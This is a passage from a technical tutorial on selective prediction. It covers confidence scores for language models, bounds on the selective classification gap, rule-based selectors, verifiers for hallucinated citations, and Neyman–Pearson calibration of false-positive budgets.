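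Deep Gamblers also learns prediction and rejection together, but it had the highest error rate on that dataset, at 17.0%. The choice of score mattered more for ensembles, whose error rate fell from 12.9% to 9.5% when they used the softmax score instead of their own.

If joint training mainly improves the classifier, it can lower selective risk while the selector still accepts the same share of wrong outputs. A user with a false-positive limit should therefore check whether the false-positive rate has changed.

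### Scores for language models

Language models write answers as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and compute a probability for each one. The simplest score is the average log-probability of the answer's n tokens:

s(x) = (1/n) Σ_t log p(token t, given the question and the earlier tokens).

The probability a model assigns to its answer comes from the same run that produced the answer, but it reflects the wording as well as the content. A model may split its probability between "Paris" and "The answer is Paris", so each phrasing gets a lower probability than the model gives to the fact itself.

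Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning, regardless of wording. The user samples several answers to the same question, groups those that mean the same, and computes −Σ q_k log q_k, where q_k is the share of answers in group k. Low entropy means high confidence. In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, the system samples ten answers, and a smaller language model groups two answers together if each implies the other. The entropy is zero if all ten answers mean the same and 0.61 if they split seven to three.

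Semantic entropy misses any wrong answer that the model gives every time. It also produces many ties, because ten answers can form only 42 different combinations of group sizes. When Qwen3 4B answered trivia questions, many answers, both correct and wrong, had an entropy at or near zero. If 30% of a model's wrong answers have zero entropy, accepting every zero-entropy answer gives a false-positive rate of 30%, so a user with a 10% limit can accept only a random third of them.

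Stated confidence is a number or word that the model writes when the user asks how sure it is. It can be used even when the user has no access to the model's probabilities, but it may not match the model's accuracy. It can also be too coarse to meet a strict false-positive limit, as in the brain MRI study, where slices with the same stated confidence had to be accepted or rejected together.

A correctness probe uses the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. The user collects questions, checks the model's answers, and trains a small classifier to predict from the activations which answers are correct. The probe in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* is a logistic regression,

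P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h(x) + b))),

where h(x) is the vector of activations at the last token before the model starts to answer, and training sets w and b. This probe can withhold an answer before the model has written any of it. For the same reason, it cannot notice a slip in the particular answer that follows. It also needs labeled examples, 700 for each model and dataset in this case.

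### Combining entropy with a correctness probe

Entropy and the probe partly measure different things. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* reports rank correlations between them of 0.34 to 0.54 on trivia questions, across four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The probe gave different scores to many of the Qwen answers that were tied at zero entropy, and it often scored the wrong answers as riskier. The paper therefore combines both signals in another logistic regression and tests it on trivia, biomedical and medical exam questions.

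The table shows AUROC averaged over the study's 12 pairs of model and dataset. AUROC is the chance that a random correct answer scores higher than a random wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The "entropy predictor" is a second probe that estimates from the activations whether semantic entropy would be high, without sampling ten answers.

| Score | AUROC alone | AUROC with the correctness probe | Pairs improved |
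|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.64 | 0.73 | 10 of 12 |
| Entropy predictor | 0.69 | 0.74 | 9 of 12 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.76 | 0.76 | 5 of 12 |

The correctness probe alone averaged 0.73. It clearly improves the two scores that need little compute, and combined with the entropy predictor it comes close to semantic entropy without generating ten extra answers. Adding the probe to semantic entropy brought no gain on average. On medical questions, the effect ranged from the largest gain, with Gemma 3 4B (AUROC rose from 0.70 to 0.79), to the largest loss, with Ministral 8B (0.77 to 0.63). Each test set had only 150 questions, so many of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

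Part of the loss may come from how the study trained the combination. It fitted the final regression on the same examples as the probe, and a probe looks more accurate on its training examples than on new ones. The study calls the resulting bias mild, but for Ministral on medical questions, the combination scored 0.63, much closer to the probe's 0.57 than to the stronger signal's score. Training the combination on examples the probe has not seen would avoid this problem.

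### How far a score is from a perfect ranking

The previous section introduced the selective classification gap, the distance between the accuracy of the accepted outputs and the oracle ceiling. With a for base accuracy and c for coverage, Rabanser and Papernot bound the gap as follows:

min(1, a/c) − accuracy at coverage c ≤ ε_Bayes + ε_approx + ε_rank + ε_stat + ε_misc.

The bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of n test examples. In the table, η(x) is again the probability that the classifier's label for x is correct.

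| Term | What it measures | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| ε_Bayes | How often even the best possible classifier would be wrong on the accepted inputs | Cleaner or repeated labels, if the noise is in the labels |
| ε_approx | How far the classifier is from the best possible one on the accepted inputs | A larger or better pretrained model |
| ε_rank | Average η(x) over the best share c of inputs, minus average η(x) over the accepted inputs | A score that uses more information |
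| ε_stat | Sampling noise, a constant times √(log(1/δ)/n) | More test data |
| ε_misc | Imperfect training, changes in the data, noise in the threshold, tied scores | Better training, data from the place of use, finer scores |

Two classifiers with 80% accuracy show the difference between ambiguity and bad ranking. The first has an 80% chance of being right on every input. At 50% coverage the ceiling is 100%, but every selector gets 80%. This 20-point gap comes from ambiguity, and ε_rank is zero because all inputs are equally likely to be classified correctly. The second classifier is always right on half of its inputs and right 60% of the time on the rest. At 50% coverage, a perfect ranking gives 100% accuracy and a random one gives 80%, so the random selector's 20-point gap comes entirely from bad ranking.

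The five terms are better read as a list of causes than as shares that add up to the gap. If ε_approx is the accuracy lost compared with the best possible classifier, then ε_Bayes and ε_approx sum to the selective risk. The gap can never exceed the selective risk, so these two terms are already at least as large as the gap before ε_rank is added. The terms also interact, since a stronger model usually has better softmax scores, which lowers both ε_approx and ε_rank.

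Rabanser and Papernot tested the causes separately. On artificial data consisting of two interlocking crescents of points, the gap grew as they made the crescents overlap more. It was also larger for a model limited to a straight boundary than for a small neural network. On CIFAR-100 and on photographs of cars, larger networks had smaller gaps.

They also tested Gemma 3, a family of language models, on multiple-choice questions, using the softmax probability of the first answer token as the confidence score. On the general-knowledge test MMLU, the 4-billion-parameter model had an accuracy of 59.6% and was 10.7 points below the ceiling on average over all coverages. The 12-billion-parameter model had an accuracy of 74.5% and an average gap of 8.2 points. On ARC-Challenge science questions, the average gap was 11.4 points for the smaller model and 9.1 for the larger one.

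For the smaller model, the gap was 1.8 points on the easiest quarter of MMLU and 31.6 points on what Rabanser and Papernot call the noisiest quarter. They attribute the difference to ambiguity in the questions. However, they chose the quarters by how well people and language models agreed, and low agreement can also mean that a question is clear but hard for the model. The gap varies greatly between questions, but this comparison does not isolate ε_Bayes.

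Users can check their own confidence score with a test from Rabanser and Papernot, who trained a small network on a classifier's internal features to predict which of its outputs were wrong, much like the correctness probe for language models. If this predictor beats the classifier's own confidence, the features contain information that the score does not use. On CIFAR-10, the predictor gained almost nothing. On CIFAR-100, it gained a lot over the softmax score, with or without temperature scaling, but little over a deep ensemble. On the car photographs, it clearly beat every score except the ensemble's.

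The check has two limits. It compares squared errors, so a badly calibrated score can do worse even if it ranks outputs well. Users should therefore calibrate the score first. Also, a stronger predictor might succeed where this one fails.

### When high confidence means almost nothing

Zha, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Trace2Policy*, describe a system that decides appeals about who is liable for damaged parcels at a Chinese logistics company. They turned the auditors' rules into a Python program of 1,193 lines, which approves or rejects each appeal without calling a language model. The program also gives each decision a confidence label. They examined these labels on 139 cases that they had kept out of rule development:

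| | High confidence | Lower confidence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decision | 72 | 31 | 103 |
| Wrong decision | 23 | 13 | 36 |
| Total | 95 | 44 | 139 |

A selector that accepts the high-confidence decisions has a true-positive rate of 70% and a false-positive rate of 64%. Accepting the same share of cases (68%) at random would give about 68% for both. Accuracy is 74.1% on all cases and 75.8% on the accepted ones, so the company would send 44 cases to people and raise accuracy on the rest by less than two points. With only 36 wrong decisions, the 95% interval for the false-positive rate runs from about 48% to 78%. This includes the true-positive rate, so the high-confidence label may carry no information about whether a decision is correct.

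The label is poorly suited to a 10% false-positive limit either way. Accepting all the high-confidence cases far exceeds the limit, and the label gives no way to rank them. Accepting about one in six of them at random would lower the false-positive rate to 10%, but it would also lower the true-positive rate to 11%, and about 24% of the accepted decisions would still be wrong.

The program's errors suggest why the label failed. In 23 of the 36 wrong decisions, the program approved an appeal that it should have rejected. Language models given written versions of the rules got 22 of these 23 right. Their explanations repeatedly included the principle that an earlier audit finding stands unless the appeal brings new evidence. The program had no such rule in the branch that handled most of these cases, so the rule could not lower its confidence. Zha and colleagues conclude that the label cannot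 be used to decide which cases to escalate, and that this would require a separate classifier.

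## Rules that decide which outputs to accept

A selector can use a rule instead of a confidence score, accepting an output only if it passes a stated test. The test might require that a cited paper appears in a database, that a second model gives the same label, or that the label is physically possible, which excludes "walking" for someone moving at 90 km/h. A rule can also withhold outputs for kinds of input on which the classifier often fails.

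Gao, Singh and Mooney (2022), in *Towards Automated Error Analysis*, learned rules of this last kind from a model's mistakes. For example, ViLBERT, a model that answers questions about pictures, was wrong 82.7% of the time when a question began with "what" and asked about a "letter", because it could not read text in images. The 404 rules for ViLBERT covered 14.1% of its errors, and the 81 rules for RoBERTa, a language model answering common-sense questions, covered 60.8%. A selector that withheld only the outputs these rules catch would have a false-positive rate of about 86% for ViLBERT and 39% for RoBERTa.

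Gao and colleagues aimed to describe some errors precisely, which suits debugging better than selection. Rules that reject only known failures accept all other outputs, including errors that nobody has described yet. Accepting only confirmed outputs can make it easier to meet a strict false-positive limit, but it also rejects more correct outputs.

### Agreement between models

Suppose a selector accepts model A's answer to a four-option question only when model B picks the same option. If B is wrong 10% of the time, independently of A, and picks among the three wrong options at random, the selector will accept about 3% of A's errors.

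Real models share many more errors than that. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when several models failed on the same question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. At that rate, if B failed on half of the questions that A got wrong, the agreement rule would accept more than 40% of A's errors. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Choosing models from different companies may not help. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), a Google model and a model from the company Writer, with no publicly stated link, agreed on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models also shared more of their errors.

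A rule can also accept an answer when repeated samples from one model agree. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed runs that sampled 50 answers to each question from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and 48% of those majority answers were wrong. Since its majority answer was right in only 48% of all cases, a rule that accepts at 80% agreement would have a false-positive rate of about 71% and a true-positive rate of about 83%. For the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, prompted to reason step by step, the rates would be about 39% and 73%, so the rule would far exceed a 10% false-positive limit with either model.

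### Learning rules from a classifier's errors

Xi, Scaria and colleagues (2023), in *Rule-Based Error Detection and Correction to Operationalize Movement Trajectory Classification*, studied networks that label GPS tracks as walking, cycling, bus, car or train. They learned one error-detection rule for each label i, of the form

error(x) ← pred_i(x) ∧ (cond_1(x) ∨ cond_2(x) ∨ …).

The rule marks an output as an error if the network predicted label i and at least one condition holds. One condition is that the speed exceeds a limit taken from the training data. The others come from separate yes-or-no classifiers, one for each travel mode. The designer lists the possible conditions, and the algorithm picks which to use for each label.

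Let P be the precision for a label, meaning the share of outputs with that label that are correct, and let R be its recall, the share of true cases that get the label. If a rule flags a share s of the outputs with that label, and a share c of the flagged ones are wrong, then withholding them changes the two measures as follows:

gain in precision = s · (c − (1 − P)) / (1 − s)

loss of recall = (1 − c) · s · R / P.

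Xi and colleagues proved the recall formula and showed that the gain in precision is at most c · s. *Probabilistic Foundations for Metacognition via Hybrid-AI* (Shakarian, Simari and Bastian, 2025) derives the exact gain and proves both results without assuming that conditions and errors are independent. Precision rises only if c exceeds 1 − P, so the flagged outputs must be wrong more often than outputs with that label usually are.

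Suppose a network labels 1,000 tracks "walk", 800 of them correctly, and finds 90% of all walks. A rule rejects 150 of these labels, 135 of which are wrong. Precision rises from 80% to 92.4%, and recall falls by 1.7 points. The rule accepts 785 of the 800 correct labels, a true-positive rate of 98.1%, but it also accepts 65 of the 200 wrong ones, a false-positive rate of 32.5%.

The learning algorithm starts with no conditions and a limit ε on lost recall. At each step it adds the condition that catches the most additional errors while keeping the loss within the limit. It stops when no remaining condition fits. With ε at 5 points, the rule in the example could flag at most 44 correct labels. A condition adds little if earlier ones already catch the same errors, and this property lets Xi and colleagues use a fast step-by-step search with a known approximation guarantee.

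This procedure limits the number of correct outputs lost and then catches as many errors as it can. A false-positive budget instead sets the number of errors the rule must catch, and the aim is to lose as few correct outputs as possible. With a 10% budget, the conditions in the example would have to catch at least 180 of the 200 errors. A user could adapt the search by adding, at each step, the condition that catches the most new errors per correct output lost, until the rule catches 180.

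Xi and colleagues tested their rules on three networks. The rules caught 98.2%, 94.1% and 78.0% of the errors, so the false-positive rates were 1.8%, 5.9% and 22.0%. For each network, at least 98.7% of the flagged labels were wrong. These figures are remarkable for networks with an accuracy of about 75%. If they held on new data, the best selector would accept nearly all the correct labels, and fewer than 1% of its accepted labels would be wrong. The figures need to be confirmed on fresh tracks before anyone relies on them, especially since Xi and colleagues learned the rules from the networks' own training data.

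Using the rules to replace wrong labels helped much less. Accuracy rose from 74.7% to 76.0% for one network and stayed at 75.5% for another. Shakarian and colleagues explain why detection is easier. Suppose that, among the flagged "walk" labels, 40% really are walks, 35% are bicycle rides and 25% are bus trips. "Walk" is wrong for 60% of these outputs, but any other label would be wrong for at least 65%, so withholding them is useful while relabeling them would lower accuracy. *Error Detection and Correction for Interpretable Mathematics in Large Language Models* (2025) applies the same kind of rule to equations written by language models, then prompts the model to correct its answer and lists the rules that the answer triggered.

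### Meeting a budget with two rules

*Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments* explains that a yes-or-no rule has only one pair of false-positive and true-positive rates. If its false-positive rate is above the fixed limit, the user has no threshold to tighten but can combine rules to get other pairs.

If rules A and B have false-positive rates α_A and α_B, a selector that accepts an output only when both rules do has a false-positive rate no higher than the smaller of the two. A selector that accepts when either rule does has a rate of α_A + α_B minus the share of errors that both accept, so its rate is at most the sum. Both limits hold however much the rules' mistakes overlap. The user can also choose between the rules at random for each output, applying A with probability p and B otherwise. According to *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook,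 this gives a false-positive rate of pα_A + (1 − p)α_B, and the true-positive rates combine in the same way.

Take a classifier with 800 correct outputs and 200 wrong ones, and a budget of 10%, or 20 accepted errors:

| Selector | Wrong outputs accepted | False-positive rate | Correct outputs accepted | True-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule A | 30 | 15% | 600 | 75% |
| Rule B | 16 | 8% | 480 | 60% |
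| Both must accept | 10 | 5% | 400 | 50% |
| Either may accept | 36 | 18% | 680 | 85% |
| A with probability 2/7, otherwise B | 20 | 10% | 514 | 64% |

Rule A exceeds the allowed false-positive rate, and rule B stays below it. Choosing between them at random meets the limit exactly and accepts 34 more correct outputs than using B alone.

The user can do slightly better by accepting everything that B accepts, plus a random fifth of the outputs that only A accepts. Of the outputs that only A accepts, 200 are correct and 20 are wrong, so a fifth of them adds 40 correct and 4 wrong, for a total of 520 correct outputs with the same 20 errors. Together, two rules sort outputs into four groups, which serve as a coarse confidence score.

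With random selection, the false-positive rate is 10% only on average, so a particular batch may exceed 10%. Two identical cases can also get different treatment, which is hard to justify to the people affected.

### Checking citations with rules and language models

Language models sometimes invent references, and some of these are published. A check of the 4,841 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a large machine-learning conference, found 53 with fabricated citations. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) presents a benchmark of 2,526 citations for testing tools that detect fabricated ones. It has 1,036 valid citations and 1,490 hallucinated ones of 14 types, including identifiers that don't resolve and real papers listed with the wrong authors.

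In Kim and colleagues' terms, a false positive is a valid citation that a tool wrongly flags. The table converts their results on the 1,119 entries of the development set to the rates of a selector that accepts citations, so the false-positive rate is the share of hallucinated entries accepted and the true-positive rate is the share of valid ones accepted:

| Verifier | False-positive rate | True-positive rate |
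|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.4% | 95.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 16.3% | 58.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.4% | 84.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 8.9% | 29.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.4% | 83.9% |
| GPT-5.1 with database lookups | 3.3% | 52.2% |
| bibtex-updater, accepting undecided entries | 18.0% | 94.9% |
| bibtex-updater, withholding undecided entries | 1.3% | 86.0% |
| Cascade of bibtex-updater and Sonnet 4.6 | 1.0% | 96.3% |

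DeepSeek-V3.2 and Sonnet 4.6 both meet a 10% budget, but DeepSeek accepts fewer than a third of the valid citations and Sonnet accepts 84%.

The rule-based verifier, bibtex-updater, searches several bibliographic databases, picks the record with the most similar title and authors, and compares the other details field by field. It could not decide on 154 entries. If the user accepts those entries, about 109 hallucinated citations get through, compared with about 8 if the user withholds them. Most of the tool's false-positive rate therefore depends on how the user handles undecided entries. Among the entries it did decide, bibtex-updater caught 99.2% of hallucinated citations and wrongly flagged 5.6% of valid ones.

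The cascade uses rules to classify the clear entries and sends the rest to a language model. The rules classified 498 entries as valid and 384 as hallucinated, and the remaining 237 went to Sonnet 4.6, which could make up to five database searches for each. Sonnet classified 151 of them as hallucinated and 2 as valid, and left 84 unresolved. The cascade withheld the unresolved entries and accepted 494 valid citations and 6 hallucinated ones. On a separate test set of 831 entries, it accepted 94.2% of the valid citations and 1.0% of the hallucinated ones.

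The cascade accepts many more valid entries than bibtex-updater alone because the rules marked about 50 more entries valid in the cascade than in the separate run. Sonnet added only two acceptances. If a person will check every withheld citation anyway, the language model saves almost no work here, although it does separate likely fabrications from unclear cases. GPT-5.1 in the same role accepted 11 of the 237 entries, and the published rates imply that at least 10 of those were hallucinated.

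Kim and colleagues warn that they developed bibtex-updater together with the benchmark, so the results for bibtex-updater and the cascade are upper bounds. The benchmark also includes a valid entry only if at least two databases contain its title, which favours any tool that uses databases. Most of the hallucinated entries are real citations that the team altered, and only 108 come from documented incidents.

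A more independent test used 341 citations that other researchers had collected from ChatGPT. With undecided entries counted as valid, bibtex-updater accepted 7.1% of the hallucinated citations and 92.4% of the valid ones. All 12 hallucinated citations it accepted were undecided entries, so withholding those entries would have excluded them all.

### Combining three databases

Kim and colleagues also tested simple rules that look for a matching title in three databases, Crossref, OpenAlex and arXiv:

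| Accept a citation if its title appears in | False-positive rate | True-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| All three databases | 16.5% | 27.1% |
| At least two | 58.3% | 79.9% |
| At least one | 74.9% | 95.1% |

Requiring matches in more databases lowers both the false-positive rate and the share of valid citations accepted. Even the strictest rule exceeds a 10% false-positive rate, because a real title with the wrong authors or venue still matches in every database. It also rejects nearly three quarters of the valid citations, because each database covers only part of the literature. GPT-5.1 with database lookups made a similar mistake, often flagging a paper as soon as one database had no record of it. To address these problems, bibtex-updater treats a missing record as evidence against a citation only when all its sources lack the paper, and it checks the records it finds for contradictions.

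### When hallucinated citations are rare

More than half of the benchmark's entries are hallucinated, a far higher share than in real papers. Kim and colleagues therefore calculate what share of flagged citations would really be hallucinated if the overall share were π:

precision of flags = D · π / (D · π + F · (1 − π)),

where D is the share of hallucinated citations flagged and F is the share of valid ones flagged. For 10,000 citations with π at 2%, this gives:

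| Verifier | Hallucinated, accepted | Valid, flagged | Precision of flags | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 105 | 490 | 16% | 1.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17 | 1,578 | 10% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 18 | 6,880 | 3% | 0.6% |
| Cascade with Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 363 | 35% | 0.02% |

Nearly all accepted citations are valid whichever verifier the user picks, because 98% of the citations were valid before verification. False alarms make extra work for the people who check the flags. Even with the cascade, about two flags in three are false alarms, and the precision of its flags drops to 12% when 0.5% of citations are invalid.

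Gemini 2.5 Pro has the most precise flags of any verifier that Kim and colleagues did not design, yet it accepts more than half of the hallucinated citations. They recommend verifiers with few false alarms when reviewers' time is short, and verifiers that catch more fabrications when a fabricated citation in print is much worse than an extra check. A 10% false-positive budget fits the second case and excludes Gemini, because it allows at most 10% of hallucinated citations to be accepted.

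### Rules and scores compared

Rules are easier to audit than scores. When bibtex-updater flags a citation, it gives a reason such as "venue mismatch", which the author can check in a minute, whereas a score of 0.43 gives the author nothing to check. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Rule-Based Models*, Kim (2022) notes that companies use rules for loan approval and fraud detection partly for this reason. But a rule outputs only true or false, so it cannot show which decisions are borderline. Kim proposes a separate statistical model to estimate how likely the rules are to be wrong on each input and withhold the doubtful decisions.

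A user who writes a rule must also decide what counts as an error. Entries of four of the benchmark's 14 types describe real papers inaccurately, for example by naming the wrong conference. These make up about a quarter of the benchmark's hallucinated entries. The machine-learning conference ICML does not count a wrong venue as a hallucination. When Kim, Brendel and Reizinger rescored the tools on the test set, counting any flag on these four types as a false positive, bibtex-updater overtook the cascade.

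Rules tend to cover fewer inputs, and their coverage can drop sharply in a new field. The rule-based bibtex-updater reached a decision on only 29% of 152 valid biomedical citations. It wrongly flagged some of those, so a selector that withheld undecided entries would have accepted about 18% of the valid citations. Adding Sonnet 4.6 as a second stage raised this to 81%, while accepting 2.5% of the hallucinated entries. Sonnet accounted for most of the acceptances on biomedical papers but almost none on machine-learning papers, where the rules fitted well.

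Rules and language models also make different errors. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) studied rule-based programs that compare a mathematical answer with a known solution. More than 99% of the answers the programs accepted were correct, but they rejected 14% of correct answers on average, often because of a difference in format such as "180 minutes" for "3 hours". They rejected more correct answers from stronger models. On a wider range of subjects, *General-Reasoner* (2025) reports that a rule-based checker accepted 22.2% of the answers that Gemini 2.0 Flash judged correct, while a model-based checker accepted 78.7%.

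These checkers need the right answer in advance, so they cannot select outputs for new questions, but they show how exact matching fails. An unexpected format usually makes a rule reject a correct output, which lowers the true-positive rate without adding false positives. Language models that write out a judgment can make the more dangerous error of accepting wrong answers. Huang and colleagues caused this error by inserting empty characters or garbled text. Running the rules first and using a model only to check rejected answers recovered about 3 points of the lost correct answers, and over 98% of accepted answers were still correct.

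Neither kind of selector stays fixed when it depends on outside services. With the same prompt and settings, Claude Opus 4.7 wrongly flagged 7.2% of the valid citations in May 2026 and 15.4% in September. In one run of a citation checker, 53.7% of entries had at least one database lookup that never completed. Using access keys and sending requests more slowly cut this to 10.0%. A rule that treats a failed lookup as a missing paper will withhold valid citations whenever a database is down.

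## Setting the threshold so that the budget holds on new data

The user has to choose a selector's threshold using a limited number of labeled outputs. The obvious method is to collect some of the classifier's wrong outputs and set the threshold so that the selector accepts a share of them equal to the budget α. With 100 wrong outputs and a 10% budget, the selector would accept exactly 10.

Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, tested this method in a simulation. They drew 1,000 data sets of 1,000 points each, with about half the points in class 0, with scores centered on 0, and the rest in class 1, with scores centered on 2. In each data set they chose the lowest threshold that accepted at most 5% of the class 0 points. Because they knew the distributions, they could calculate the true false-positive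 rate at every threshold. Only about half of the chosen thresholds kept that rate under 5%. Averaging the rate over five separate parts of the data, a form of cross-validation, worked no better.

The method fails because it fits the threshold to one sample. If that sample has unusually few high-scoring errors, the threshold ends up too low, which happens about as often as it ends up too high. With 100 wrong outputs and a 10% budget, the true false-positive rate exceeds 10% for 58% of calibration sets and 15% for about one in ten. More data makes the typical excess smaller, but the chance of exceeding the budget stays near one half.

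Even a threshold that keeps the false-positive rate within budget on average can often exceed it. If a threshold accepts 9 of the 100 wrong outputs in the calibration set, its true rate averages 9.9% but exceeds 10% for 45% of calibration sets. *Tensor Neyman-Pearson Classification* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) makes the same objection to controlling an error rate only on average. It also reports that neural networks for classifying molecules can exceed the desired error limit in 70% to 90% of repeated experiments, even when overall accuracy is high.

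### The Neyman–Pearson threshold

Neyman–Pearson classification caps one kind of error and makes the other as rare as possible under that cap. Class 0 is by convention the class whose errors the user wants to cap. For a selector, class 0 is the classifier's wrong outputs and class 1 its correct ones. The algorithm of Tong and colleagues then works as follows:

1. Fix the confidence score, using no data from the calibration set.
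2. Score the n wrong outputs in the calibration set.
3. Sort their scores from lowest to highest, T₍₁₎ ≤ T₍₂₎ ≤ … ≤ T₍ₙ₎.
4. For each rank k, calculate v(k) = Σ_{j=k}^{n} C(n, j) (1 − α)^j α^(n−j), where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j items from n.
5. Find the smallest k for which v(k) ≤ δ, and accept a new output only if its score is above T₍ₖ₎.

The correct outputs in the calibration set do not affect the threshold and are useful only for estimating how many correct outputs the selector will accept.

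The sum v(k) is an upper limit on the violation probability, the chance that the true false-positive rate exceeds α. To see why, let t be the score that a share α of all the classifier's wrong outputs exceed. The selector exceeds the budget only if its threshold is below t, which requires at least k of the n calibration errors to score below t. Each error scores below t with probability 1 − α, independently of the others. The number below t therefore follows a binomial distribution, and the chance that it is at least k is v(k).

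The argument doesn't depend on the shape of the score distribution, so it holds for softmax probabilities, semantic entropy, or any other score. It holds even for a useless score, although the selector will then accept few correct outputs. If scores never tie, v(k) is the exact violation probability.

With 100 wrong outputs and δ at 5%, the results are:

| Budget α | Rank k | Wrong outputs accepted, of 100 | Violation probability | If one more were accepted |
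|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99 | 1 | 3.7% | 11.8% |
| 10% | 96 | 4 | 2.4% | 5.8% |
| 20% | 87 | 13 | 4.7% | 8.0% |

A 10% budget therefore allows only 4 of the 100 errors through, compared with 10 under the obvious method. In the simulation, thresholds chosen this way kept the true rate below 5% in at least 95% of the data sets.

*FactTest* (Nie, Hou and colleagues, 2025) applies this kind of guarantee to language models. It caps the selector's false-positive rate, which here is the probability that a hallucinated answer passes as truthful. On question-answering benchmarks, abstaining from questions that failed the test improved accuracy by over 40%. Such a gain depends on how many questions the model leaves unanswered.

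### How many wrong outputs the calibration set needs

The strictest threshold available is the highest score among the n wrong outputs. It accepts none of them, and its violation probability is (1 − α)ⁿ, the chance that all n scored below t. For this to be at most δ, the calibration set needs

n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α).

The table gives the smallest n for several budgets. The last two columns show the average number of labeled outputs needed to find that many errors when δ is 5%.

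| Budget α | n for δ = 10% | n for δ = 5% | n for δ = 1% | Labels, 80% accurate | Labels, 95% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 230 | 299 | 459 | 1,495 | 5,980 |
| 5% | 45 | 59 | 90 | 295 | 1,180 |
| 10% | 22 | 29 | 44 | 145 | 580 |
| 20% | 11 | 14 | 21 | 70 | 280 |

(The discussion in Tong, Feng and Li's paper swaps two of these figures, giving 45 for a 10% budget with δ at 5% and 29 for a 5% budget with δ at 10%.)

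A more accurate classifier needs more labels because it makes fewer errors to calibrate on. For a 95% accurate classifier, 1,180 labels yield 59 errors on average, but about half of all samples of that size will contain fewer. To be 95% sure of getting at least 59 errors, the user needs about 1,450 labels.

Training the score can also use up scarce examples. Tong and colleagues applied their algorithm to records of state-led mass killings, where class 0, the onset of a killing, accounted for 60 of 6,365 observations. Their method trains on half of class 0, which leaves 30 observations for calibration. That is enough for a 10% limit with δ at 10%, but not for a 5% limit. A correctness probe likewise needs some of the held-out errors for training, whereas a softmax score leaves all of them for calibration.

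The minimum produces a valid threshold but not a good one. The next table uses a 10% budget, δ at 5%, and the normally distributed scores from the section on budgets, with means 1.5 standard deviations apart:

| Wrong outputs n | Accepted at most | Average true false-positive rate | True-positive rate at that rate | Labels, 95% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 0 | 3.3% | 37% | 580 |
| 100 | 4 | 5.0% | 44% | 2,000 |
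| 300 | 21 | 7.3% | 52% | 6,000 |
| 1,000 | 84 | 8.5% | 55% | 20,000 |
| No limit | | 10% | 59% | |

With 29 errors, the selector has to target a false-positive rate so far below the budget that it accepts 37% of correct outputs instead of 59%. With 300 errors, most of that loss is gone. Going from 300 to 1,000 errors raises acceptance by only 3 percentage points and requires 14,000 more labels, which few users will find worthwhile.

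Users who want different limits for different types of error need enough examples of each type. *HNPclassifier* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes software for classes ordered by importance, such as stages of a disease. The software sets a separate limit on how often each class gets a less serious label. A hospital could similarly calibrate its selector twice, on missed tumors alone with a 5% budget and on all errors with a 10% budget, and then use the higher threshold. With δ at 5% for each budget, the calibration set would need at least 59 missed tumors, and the chance of exceeding either budget would be at most 10%.

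Some data sets are too small for these methods. Tong, Xia and colleagues (2020) give the example of a lung cancer data set in *Neyman-Pearson classification*, with 181 patients, of whom only 31 had mesothelioma. If mesothelioma is class 0, a 5% limit needs nearly twice as many mesothelioma cases as the data set contains, even if none are set aside for training. They propose assuming that the features in each class follow a normal distribution and calculating the threshold from estimated means and variances. This removes the minimum sample size, but the guarantee then depends on the assumption, and 31 cases are too few to check whether it holds for the highest-scoring 5%. A normal distribution would fit softmax probabilities poorly because they tend to cluster near 1.

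### Tied scores

The confidence scores that language models write out take very few distinct values. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, found that Qwen3-32B produced only eight different values on a set of film-review sentences, and that more than half of its scores were 95%. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) reports that six models used between 15 and 28 of the 101 whole numbers from 0 to 100. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a score of 100 on 68.4% of items.

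Suppose that 30 of 100 wrong outputs have a stated confidence of 100 and the budget is 10%. The threshold, the 96th smallest score, is then 100. No output can score above 100, so the selector accepts nothing, which satisfies the guarantee but is useless. If the user changes the rule from "above" to "at or above", the selector accepts 30% of the wrong outputs, three times the budget.

One remedy is to break ties at random by attaching a random number to every output, in the calibration set and in use. The guarantee then holds as it does for continuous scores. In this example, the selector would accept about one in six of the outputs with a confidence of 100. If 60% of correct outputs are in that group, the true-positive rate is about 10%. Breaking ties with a second score, such as the probability of the answer's tokens, also preserves the guarantee if the user fixes the rule before calibration.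 This should accept more correct outputs than random tie-breaking if the second score helps distinguish correct from incorrect outputs among those tied.

Merdjanovska and colleagues instead make the stated number itself finer. When a model writes "95", it also assigns probabilities to the digits it could have written in each place. Their score is the average over those digits:

s = Σ_d 10d · P(tens digit = d) + Σ_d d · P(units digit = d).

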